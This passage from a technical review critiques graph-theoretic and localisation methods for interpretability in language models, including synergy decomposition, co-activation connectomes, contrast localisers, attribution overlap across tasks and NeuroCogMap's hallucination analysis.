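Such edges distort whole-network measures in simulations. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, simulated activity on networks with known links, then tried to recover the links from the activity. Pairwise methods overestimated clustering and the small-world coefficient and underestimated path lengths. More data didn't help, because it made more of the indirect associations statistically significant. This is a particular concern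 for language models, because researchers can collect almost unlimited data from them.

*Networks* generated 100 random networks of 80 nodes and kept the 351 strongest correlations in each. The resulting graphs were more clustered than random graphs every time, although the underlying networks were random. In *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, pairwise correlation inflated the small-world index for all four types of network tested, whether or not they were small-world. As with modularity, comparing the results with rewired graphs does not correct for this inflation. Huang and colleagues used that comparison for their small-world index.

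### Paths on a directed causal graph

A graph of causal influences avoids these false edges, but its edges need directions. Suppose nodes 1 to 4 of the eight-node graph lie in successive layers of a model, and nodes 5 to 8 lie in the same four layers. The bridge then runs from node 5 in the first layer to node 4 in the last. If we ignore directions, node 1 can reach node 8 through nodes 4 and 5. But that path runs from the first layer to the last, back to the first, and forward again, which is impossible in a single pass.

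When the connections have directions, only 13 ordered pairs of nodes have a path, and global efficiency falls from 0.679 to 13/56, or 0.23. Directions also change the importance of the bridge, because node 4 only receives input from other nodes and node 5 only sends output. Removing either node therefore breaks no path between other nodes, although both would have appeared to be the essential links in an undirected analysis.

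Layers also limit how high global efficiency can be. Of the 450,912 ordered pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B, only 220,416 run from an earlier layer to a later one, so the maximum is 0.49. Random graphs used for comparison should have the same layers. The directed version of local efficiency in *Towards a Quantitative Theory of Digraph-Based Complexes* (2024) has a similar problem because it averages over all pairs of neighbours. In a feedforward model, the relevant pairs are those in which one neighbour sends input to the unit and the other receives its output.

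A directed graph needs weights too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a graph in which every earlier unit has an edge to the output. The smallest GPT-2 has 157 such edges, from 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the input embedding. Without weights, every unit is one step from the output, whether or not it contributes anything.

If weights are causal influences, adding their inverses is a poor measure of distance. In a linear model, influences multiply along a path, so two successive edges of 0.1 transmit an effect of 0.01. The usual formula gives a distance of 10 + 10 = 20, and so an efficiency of 1/20, or 0.05. Using −log of each influence as the edge length fixes this, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the influences. The influences must also be direct, measured with the units in between held fixed, or the same effect counts twice.

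Even then, the shortest path can be misleading. If one path has an effect of 0.3 and another has an effect of −0.3, they cancel, but efficiency still indicates a strong connection. The shortest path may also account for little of the total influence when there are many alternatives. *Learning Connectivity of Neural Networks from a Topological Perspective* (2020) reports removing single nodes from a trained network in which each node could feed every later one. Most removals had no noticeable effect, which the paper attributes to the many remaining paths.

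### Synergy and redundancy

Correlation cannot distinguish units that duplicate each other from units that carry information only in combination. Partial information decomposition separates the two. It divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, have about a target, Y:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Redundancy (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un) from only one, and synergy (Syn) only from both together. Each source's own information is the sum of its unique part and the redundancy. That leaves one quantity to define, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give a common choice:

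$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\ I(X_2;Y)\}$$

For fair random bits, this gives:

| Target Y | Information from X₁ | From X₂ | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same bit as X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The pair of independent bits X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Exclusive-or is 1 when its two input bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but both together determine it, so all the information is synergy. When both sources are copies of the target, removing one loses no information about the target, so all the information is redundancy.

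The result for the pair of independent bits is wrong under the ordinary meanings of the terms. Each source supplies its own bit, so all the information should be unique. The minimum rule gives a positive redundancy because both sources supply the same amount of information, though about different things. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can give redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and they describe it as an upper bound on redundancy in general. Synergy equals the joint information plus the redundancy, minus the amounts the two sources supply separately, so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount.

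### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and to experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They gave the models 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. At each of the 100 tokens in a response, they recorded the length of every unit's output vector as its activation.

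For each pair of units, the sources are the two units' activations at one token, and the target is their activations at the next. ΦID, a version of the decomposition, divides the information that the sources carry about the target into 16 parts, according to how the units hold it at each token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these parts, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both.

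They averaged each unit's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the units on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A unit scores high if its interactions are more synergistic than redundant compared with those of other units, even if its synergy isn't unusually high. Among 672 heads, one with a synergy rank of 336 and the lowest redundancy rank, 1, scores 335, while one with the highest synergy rank, 672, and a redundancy rank of 400 scores only 272.

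In every model, the middle layers scored highest, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. The pattern was absent at the earliest training checkpoints of Pythia-1B and appeared gradually during training. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain the pattern.

It is less clear that the pattern reflects combined processing. Suppose two heads are independent and each repeats its own random bit at the next token. If the minimum rule sets the redundancies in ΦID, as Riedl and Rosas report for this study, persistent synergy is 2 bits, persistent redundancy is zero, and the other 14 parts sum to zero. Heads could therefore score as synergistic because their activity is steady over time and unrelated to that of other heads. Pairing one head's activity on one prompt with another head's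 on a different prompt would test this, because it removes any interaction between the heads but keeps each one steady over time.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built one weighted graph from the synergy values and another from the redundancy values. In all the models, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity. They draw a parallel with the human brain, where earlier research had found the same contrast.

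The contrast may partly come from the measures. If every pair in a graph has the same weight, w, and distance is 1/w, global efficiency is w. Larger synergy values would therefore raise global efficiency even if the synergy and redundancy graphs had the same pattern of connections, and the paper describes no rescaling to prevent this. Unlike synergy, redundancy also tends to form groups, as correlation does, because units that duplicate the same signal duplicate one another. These effects would appear in both brains and language models, so the same contrast in both is weak evidence of a shared organisation.

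### Interventions on the core

The interventions provide stronger evidence that the ranking matters. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled units one after another, either from most to least synergistic or in one of five random orders. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x} p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p'_t(x)}$$

p and p′ are the probabilities that the original and ablated models assign to each possible next token x, and T is the number of tokens in the response. Both models read the original response, so an early difference cannot build up. Removing the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more than random removal in all four models tested.

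They then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of units and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. This reduced accuracy more than adding noise to randomly chosen units did, and adding noise to redundant units reduced it least. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in charts.

A third experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each run updated half of the heads, either the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random set. Over five runs each, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, with an effect size of about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half. These effect sizes (Hedges' g) are the difference in average accuracy divided by the spread between runs, so if the spread were 0.3 percentage points, an effect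 size of 5.0 would mean a difference of 1.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, showed no significant difference between the three sets, much as Bhandari and colleagues found no advantage in training selected communities.

The main weakness of all three experiments is that they do not control for layer depth. The synergistic units are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones at either end, while random units are spread throughout the model. The results could therefore mean that middle layers matter most, regardless of their synergy. A fair comparison would use high- and low-synergy heads from the same layers. The noise experiment also tested only mathematics, so it cannot show that the core is needed specifically for tasks that combine information.

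### The limits of pairwise estimates

Decomposing pairs misses any synergy that needs three or more units. For example, if Y is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about Y, but all three together determine it. Riedl and Rosas therefore say that the study of attention heads measures only the density of pairwise synergy. A full decomposition becomes intractable at six variables because the number of parts grows so quickly. Decomposing every group of three is possible, but 672 heads form about 50 million such groups, 223 times the number of pairs.

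The choice of target also limits what the results mean. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system has synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. In the study of heads, the target is the next activation of the same two heads, which may have little to do with whether the answer is correct. Using the probability of "Helsinki" as the target would show which pairs of heads jointly carry information about that answer, but not whether the model uses that information.

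Riedl and Rosas nevertheless describe the core as causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Their paper is also not an independent assessment, because Rosas co-wrote the original study.

### The Gemma 3 connectome

Deng and Jin used graphs of learned features to compare the cortex with two versions of the language model Gemma 3, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The features came from *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's set of interpretability tools for Gemma 3. It includes skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output to ordinary transcoders. Anything that passes through the shortcut is missing from the features.

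For each layer, Deng and Jin built a graph showing which of 16,384 features were active together over a million tokens of educational web text. Both models had four properties known from the cortex, at similar values: small-world topology, modular communities, scale-free hubs (a few nodes with very many links) and a dissociation between structure and function.

A million tokens is a small sample for so many features. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand would be active together about once by chance, so an edge between rare features may depend on one or two coincidences. Short paths in these graphs also cannot mean that information passes quickly between features, because features in the same layer cannot affect one another while the model processes a fixed text.

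The abstract mentions no null model, and each of the four properties has a simpler possible explanation:

| Property | Possible explanation without brain-like organisation |
|---|---|
| Small-world topology | Features that respond to the same input form triangles, and a few chance links shorten the paths |
| Modular communities | Features for the same topic are active in the same documents |
| Scale-free hubs | Some features are active far more often than others |
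| Dissociation between structure and function | Shared input makes features active together without a direct connection |

Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, show how easily hubs arise. In their model, each node i has a random value Z_i, and each pair has a score:

$$W_{ij} = \sqrt{1-2\rho}\;Y_{ij} + \sqrt{\rho}\,(Z_i + Z_j)$$

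Y_ij is random noise, ρ sets the influence of the node values, and an edge exists if the score exceeds a threshold. With ρ = 0.25 and a density of 10%, a node whose value is two standard deviations above average links to 37% of the others, while a node two standard deviations below average links to 0.4%. In a graph of 16,384 nodes, those shares are about 6,100 and 70 links. The resulting degree distributions can look like the power laws that define scale-free networks. How often a feature is active could act as the node value Z if the edge weights do not correct for it.

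The model also produces short paths and many triangles, but its clustering approaches zero as the graph grows, and it has no communities. Cantwell and colleagues add that the model does not apply directly to correlation matrices. A more suitable comparison would be an untrained Gemma 3 with its own transcoders, run on the same text.

Even if the resemblance to the cortex held up in such tests, it would not show where in the network a function is located. If the feature for Finland and a feature for semicolons exchanged all their links, every whole-network measure would stay the same. This limitation also applies to *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which uses five such measures, including modularity and global efficiency, to compare graphs of attention heads with brain networks.

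Hubs and communities do identify particular features, which Deng and Jin place in a hierarchy from tokens through syntax and meaning to word forms. Identifying these features does not show whether they affect the output. Deng, Angstadt and colleagues (2026) address that question in a different study, where they group features by co-activation and then ablate the groups for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city".

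## Linking modules to a behaviour

Dividing the graph into modules does not show what each module does. A researcher can start from the modules and measure how each responds to the behaviour, or start from the behaviour, select the units that respond or contribute to it most, and then check which modules they belong to. Selecting units this way needs no graph, and many researchers never build one, so the resulting list is a natural standard for judging graph methods. A module is useful for locating a behaviour such as recall only if it does better than a plain list of the most responsive units, or offers something that the list cannot.

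### Contrasts and selectivity

A contrast compares units' activity on prompts that call for the behaviour with their activity on control prompts. The choice of control determines which units stand out. If the control is a string of random words, units for grammar, country names and stored facts may all respond more strongly to "The capital of Finland is". A closer control is "Helsinki is the capital of Finland. The capital of Finland is". It has the same subject and answer, but the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it.

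A common selectivity score is the t-value:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

where the bars mark a unit's average activation in each condition, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of prompts. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on recall prompts and 1.4 on copying prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With 100 prompts of each kind, t is 4.2. With ten of each kind it is 1.3, although the unit is just as selective. A high t-value can therefore come from a large difference or from a large number of prompts.

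To score a whole module, a researcher can average its units' activations on each prompt and calculate one t-value from the averages. This works badly if some units become more active during recall and others less active, because the changes cancel out. Counting the share of the module's units that respond in either direction avoids the problem.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If none of the 36,864 neurons in the smallest GPT-2 responded to recall, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about 1,843. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also discards many neurons that respond modestly.

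The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where q is the share of false positives that the researcher will tolerate. It then accepts the k smallest p-values. Suppose a graph has 30 modules, the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02, and all the others are above 0.05. With q = 0.05, the limits for the first four are 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.0050 and 0.0067, so the method accepts three modules. Bonferroni would accept only one.

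Starting from a graph allows researchers to test 30 modules instead of 36,864 neurons, so the significance threshold for each test is much less strict. This advantage disappears if only a few of a module's neurons respond, because the others dilute the module's average.

Units in a language model are also correlated, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. A permutation test accounts for this correlation. The researcher shuffles the labels "recall" and "control" among the prompts many times, each time recording the highest t-value across all units. A t-value from the original labels counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

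### Attribution

A unit can be highly selective and have no effect on the answer. Attribution patching looks for units that both respond to a difference between two prompts and influence the choice between their answers. It gives each unit the score

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\mathrm{orig}} - z_i^{\mathrm{alt}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

The two z values are the unit's activations on an original prompt and on an alternative prompt with a different correct answer. L is the original answer's score minus the alternative answer's score.

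For example, the original prompt could be "The capital of Finland is" and the alternative "The capital of Norway is". A neuron might have an activation of 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, a difference of 1.5. If raising its activation by 1 would favour "Helsinki" over "Oslo" by 0.2, its attribution is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Another neuron's activation might differ by 3.0 but have no influence on the answer, so its attribution is zero. The contrast in activations alone would rank the second neuron higher.

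The method scores every neuron at once, using one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the score will be wrong if a neuron's influence levels off or reverses as its activation changes. Researchers still need to confirm the result by ablation.

### Measuring overlap

Once researchers have a set of units for recall, they compare it with the modules or with the set for another behaviour. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units the two sets share divided by the number of different units they contain together. Two sets of 100 units that share 50 contain 150 different units, so their similarity is 50/150 = 0.33.

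The similarity expected by chance depends on the number of units in the model. Two sets of 100 units drawn at random from 10,000 would share 100 × 100/10,000 = 1 unit on average, for a similarity of about 1/199, or 0.005. They would share five or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 50 shared units is far more than chance would produce. But a Jaccard value means little without the sizes of the sets, because two random sets of 5,000 units from the same model would share 2,500 on average, which also gives a similarity of 2,500/7,500 = 0.33.

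Similarity can also be misleadingly low when the module and the recall set differ in size. A module of 1,000 units that contains all 100 recall units has a similarity of only 0.1 with the recall set. It is clearer to report the share of recall units in the module and compare it with the 10% expected by chance.

Random sets drawn from the whole model can also give too low a baseline for overlap. If both sets of 100 units lie in the same layer of 1,000, they would share ten units on average by chance. A fairer comparison draws random sets with the same number of units in each layer as the sets being tested.

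### A language localiser for language models

The exact position of the brain's language regions varies between people, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a short contrast called a localiser. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the residual stream after every layer, and ranked its entries, or units, by their t-value for the contrast. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer had 131,072 units to rank. The top 1%, or about 1,311 units, formed the "language network".

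The study covered 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using ten in each experiment. Ablating the top 1% of units destroyed the models' ability to write. Mistral-7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when randomly chosen units were ablated instead. Ablating just 0.125% of the units caused a large drop on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8), while ablating the same number of random units had little effect (0.1).

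AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the selected units on new material, which matters because units selected for a high score usually score lower on new data. As in the human language regions, the units responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled sentences, sentences with invented content words, or scrambled non-words. They also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

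This is good evidence that a simple contrast can find units the models need, but weaker evidence of a separate language system. People with damage to the language regions can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the models could no longer do any task set in words after losing their language units. So the localiser may have found units that a model needs to process any text. The selected units are also entries of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

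### Uneven results for reasoning and social tasks

Two other localisers gave less consistent results. One, for the multiple demand network (a set of brain regions that respond more strongly as tasks become harder), compared 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The other, for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe), compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

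AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units in ten models. If the arithmetic contrast finds a reasoning network, the damage should grow with the difficulty of the mathematics questions, as it did in three of the models. Ablating the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in four models.

The small number of stories may explain part of the inconsistency. Taking the top 1% always returns a set of units, even if none is selective. With ten stories in each condition, 1% of unselective units would have a t-value above about 2.55 by chance, equivalent to an apparent difference of 1.1 standard deviations. With 240 items in each condition, as in the language localiser, the difference is only 0.2 standard deviations. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small sample may also explain why the theory-of-mind units were spread more widely across layers than the others.

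A follow-up by some of the same researchers had more negative results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or one of 15 random sets. Across three social and three mathematical benchmarks, ablating the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the bottom units did the most damage. Ablating the units chosen by the arithmetic localiser also impaired performance on the social tasks more than ablating those chosen by the social localiser.

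The choice of units may explain the damage from the bottom set. Residual stream entries can be negative, and a large negative value may carry as much information as a large positive one, so the "lowest" units could include some of the most informative. This would make the bottom set a poor control, but it would not explain why the top units caused no more damage than random ones. The simplest explanation is that a single contrast with few items is not enough to locate reasoning or social inference.

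### Attribution across 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues used attribution instead of selectivity in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* and obtained much clearer results. They studied 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain:

- Language has eight tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning has 20, on arithmetic, logic and computer code.
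- Physical reasoning has nine, such as predicting whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning has nine, such as inferring how someone feels.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. For each task, they computed the attribution of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

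The neuron sets for two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard similarity of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The difference was significant in each of the six models. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, the averages were 11.1% and 3.2%, which correspond to about 262 and 81 shared neurons, compared with about one for two random sets.

These numbers also show that a domain is not a fixed set of neurons. Two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks from different domains share far more than expected by chance, perhaps because some neurons help to produce almost any answer.

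The separation depends strongly on how many neurons the researcher keeps:

| Neurons kept per task | Similarity within domains | Similarity between domains | Similarity expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Only the most important neurons are clearly specific to a domain. A researcher who kept the top 5% could reasonably say that the same models mostly share neurons between domains.

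Han and colleagues then checked whether one task's neurons mattered for other tasks. They replaced the activations of these neurons with the values from the alternative prompt and measured the loss of accuracy, here in percentage points:

| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
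| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The losses are large partly because the replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, replacing the physical-reasoning neurons' activations with their averages reduced accuracy within the domain by 1.8 points, compared with 14.9 under the original replacement, though the loss was still larger within the domain than outside it.

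### Wording as an alternative explanation

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, and that alone could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity, using four text measures. The clusters from the best measure matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clusters based on neuron overlap. Domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each text measure, though its coefficient was much smaller with the best measure (0.14) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47).

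This control covers the prompts but not the answers. Attribution at the last token will tend to favour neurons that help produce the answer, and most arithmetic tasks and many code tasks have numbers as answers. Some of the overlap within formal reasoning could therefore come from neurons that produce numbers. Comparing arithmetic tasks with code tasks that return words would help test this explanation.

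Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but fails the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest but hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. The result supports this, but GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, training data and instruction tuning. Comparing checkpoints of a single model as it learns to reason would be a stronger test.

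### Separate neurons and modularity

"Modular" in this work means that different domains depend mostly on different neurons. This differs from high modularity, Q, because the analysis includes no connections between neurons.

The two measures can give opposite results, as the eight-node graph shows. Suppose one task uses nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another uses nodes 3, 4, 7 and 8. The tasks share no nodes, so their Jaccard similarity is 0 and the graph is perfectly modular in the sense of Han and colleagues. But only 4 of the 13 edges lie inside the two sets, so Q for this division is −0.19. Conversely, if both tasks use nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6, their similarity is 1, although the graph still divides into its two original modules with a Q of 0.42.

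The existence of separate sets of neurons is therefore not evidence that a graph algorithm would find them. One could test this by building a graph for one of these models, dividing it into modules, and checking whether the modules match the four domains better than random groups with the same distribution over layers. If they did not, the graph analysis would have missed a division that a simpler method can find.

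A graph of activity on ordinary text could still have one advantage over attribution, in that it might reveal a group of units for a behaviour that nobody had thought to test. Attribution needs a behaviour that the researcher has already thought of and pairs of prompts that isolate it.

### How the overlap forms during training

Overlap can appear before a model has learned anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M from random weights and computed attributions at every step for 14 of the task types that Han and colleagues used. For each task, they kept the top 983 of the model's 98,304 neurons. They measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by 983, which gives higher values than the Jaccard similarity.

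The largest overlap was between two tasks that test whether determiners and nouns agree, such as choosing "boys" rather than "boy" after "those". One uses regular plurals and the other irregular ones. Even when the network's weights were random, the two tasks shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with about 1% for random sets of neurons. A third version of the task, which puts an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3% with either of them.

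Between 39% and 45% of the neurons for the regular and irregular tasks lay in the first layer, but the adjective task had no attribution there. The last token before the answer may explain this difference. In the first two tasks, that token is the determiner, so the same change from "that" to "those" reaches the same first-layer neurons. In the adjective task, it is an adjective, which is the same in both prompts. Pythia's first MLP receives each token's embedding before attention has added anything, so at the adjective its neurons activate identically in both prompts and their attribution must be zero.

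Li and Li do not settle on a cause, partly because inserting a random word between the determiner and the noun did not remove the first-layer attribution. That result fits the explanation above only if the inserted word differed between the two prompts. An untrained network cannot have learned agreement, so its overlap must come from the prompts and the architecture. Studies of overlap should therefore include the same model with random weights as a baseline.

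Training then increased the overlap in two sudden jumps. In one run it rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 points at step 80, reaching between 53% and 61%. A second run had jumps at similar times. The overlap grew only in language, the only domain the model had begun to learn. Overlap among the physical tasks stayed close to their overlap with other tasks, apart from a brief rise between two of them. These results are consistent with shared neurons developing as a model learns, but they cover only the earliest training steps of a small model.

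The members of the shared set also kept changing. Only 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered and left at least three times. Two tasks can therefore continue to overlap heavily while the neurons they share change, so a list of neurons from one checkpoint may not apply to a later one.

The method used to rank neurons also matters. Li and Li compared sets of neurons based on positive attributions with sets based on absolute values, which also include neurons that favour the wrong answer, and found a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28. Studies that rank neurons differently may therefore link different neurons to the same task, even in the same model.

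### NeuroCogMap

NeuroCogMap combines a graph with contrasts between behaviours. To build it, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*) took sparse features from Gemma-2-2B and grouped those that responded similarly across tasks into 270 clusters, which they call parcels after the regions of a brain atlas. They gave each parcel a written label, such as "Country Identification", estimated directed connections between parcels in different layers, and linked the parcels to broader capabilities, such as verification.

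To study hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, they compared truthful and hallucinated answers at each of these levels. They used questions that invite common misconceptions, from TruthfulQA, and plain factual questions, from NQ-Open.

In TruthfulQA, parcels with labels such as "Binary Fact-Check" were more active in truthful answers, while parcels for looking up countries and celebrities were more active in hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a failure to check what the model retrieves. In NQ-Open, by contrast, most parcels for retrieving facts were more active in truthful answers, which they interpret as better coordination of retrieval.

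The "Country Identification" parcel shows that a parcel's link to hallucination can depend on the question set. It was more active in hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, by 39.3 units, but more active in truthful answers on NQ-Open, by 39.7 units, so it can't be a parcel for hallucination in general. If Sun and colleagues had pooled the two sets, the differences might have cancelled and the parcel might have appeared irrelevant.

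Several of the reported differences are weak for an analysis with 270 parcels. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00019. The difference for celebrity knowledge on TruthfulQA meets this threshold (1.9 × 10⁻⁹), but those for "Binary Fact-Check" (0.0068) and "Country Identification" (0.0052) would not if their p-values are uncorrected. Testing connections would require a much stricter correction because 270 parcels form 36,315 pairs, although testing only structurally linked parcels would reduce that number.

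The description of one connection also conflicts with its sign. Sun and colleagues describe the coupling between two fact-retrieval parcels as weakened in hallucinated answers on NQ-Open, but they report a difference of −0.74, and by their convention negative values mean a connection was stronger in hallucinated answers. The discrepancy matters because the reported weakening is one of the main pieces of evidence that hallucination involves fragmented retrieval.

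### Detecting and changing the behaviour

Sun and colleagues also used these differences to detect hallucinations. The average AUROC over six datasets was 0.681 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.840 for Gemma-2-9B. This means that, given one hallucinated and one truthful answer, the detector would pick out the hallucinated one about two times in three for the smaller model and five times in six for the larger. For both models, it did better than the alternatives they tested, which included scores based on the model's uncertainty and a classifier trained on its hidden activations.

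The detector combines parcels, capabilities and connections, so these averages do not show how much the graph contributes. Comparing the detector with a version that uses only the parcels would show this. If the parcels-only version performed as well, the connections would be unnecessary for detection, though they might still help explain how hallucination arises.

Changing the parcels' activity, including suppressing those that were more active in hallucinated answers, improved accuracy on three factual datasets in both models. Sun and colleagues present the sizes of these gains in a chart, but they give figures for a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, changing the selected parcels raised the share that Gemma-2-2B refused from 38.3% to 98.6%.

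That large effect shows that the parcels can control refusal. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The result would be more convincing alongside the refusal rate for harmless requests.

### What the labels can support

Much of the interpretation of NeuroCogMap depends on the parcels' labels, which a language model writes from the texts that activate each parcel. When Sun and colleagues tested the labels on new examples, the labels predicted which texts would activate a parcel better than labels from random clusters, single neurons or keywords did. When they intervened on parcels, the outputs tended to change in the direction the labels predicted.

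These tests support the labels as descriptions of the texts a parcel responds to and, less strongly, of its effect on the output. They don't show that a parcel carries out the process its label names. For example, "Binary Fact-Check" suggests that the model compares a claim with its knowledge, but the parcel could just respond to text that confirms or denies something. Truthful answers to questions based on a misconception often deny the premise, so such a parcel would be more active in truthful answers even if it didn't check any claims. Comparing true and false answers that both contain a denial would distinguish between these explanations.

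The labels also influence parts of the map that are meant to support them. Sun and colleagues chose 270 parcels using a score that includes the quality of the descriptions and how little they duplicate each other, which favours divisions that are easy to label. They then assigned capabilities to four levels, from perception to application, and found that the parcels' descriptions resembled the description of their own level more than those of other levels. Some resemblance was likely because similarity of meaning was one of the criteria for linking parcels to capabilities.

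Gerasimov and colleagues found, using an untrained GPT-2, that a good label is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Labels are most useful for choosing which parcels to examine. A researcher could test an account of hallucination that depends on labels by shuffling them among the parcels and asking people who don't know which version is real to explain the results. If they found the shuffled version just as convincing, the account would depend more on the wording of the labels than on the model.

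## Testing by intervention whether a module produces the behaviour

To find out whether a module produces a behaviour, researchers have to change the module's activity, leave the rest of the model alone and see what happens. A full test has five steps:

1. Fix the list of units in the module, using one set of prompts, and keep other prompts for the test.
2. Ablate the module by replacing each unit's activation with zero or with its average.
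3. Measure the target behaviour and several unrelated ones, with and without the ablation.
4. Repeat the ablation on random sets of units that match the module in size, layer and typical activation.
5. Supply the module's activity to restore the behaviour, or to induce it where it would not normally occur.

Researchers have to define the module before they see the intervention results, because if they can revise it afterwards, they will probably find one that appears to work. Testing many modules and reporting the best has a similar effect. Suppose 30 modules matter no more for recall than their matched random sets do. Each module still has a 1 in 101 chance of harming recall more when disabled than any of 100 such sets, so the chance that at least one of the 30 does is 26%.

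To build a matched control set, the researcher picks, for each unit in the module, a unit outside it from the same layer with activations of similar size. Random sets of the same size, like those in the tests of language-selective units, are a weaker control. Without matching by layer, a module may seem important only because it lies in the middle of the model. The experiments on synergistic heads did not match by layer. Matching on activation size matters because disabling the most active units does a lot of damage whatever their function. If no match exists, for example because the module contains all the most active units in its layer, the researcher should report this.

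### A worked example

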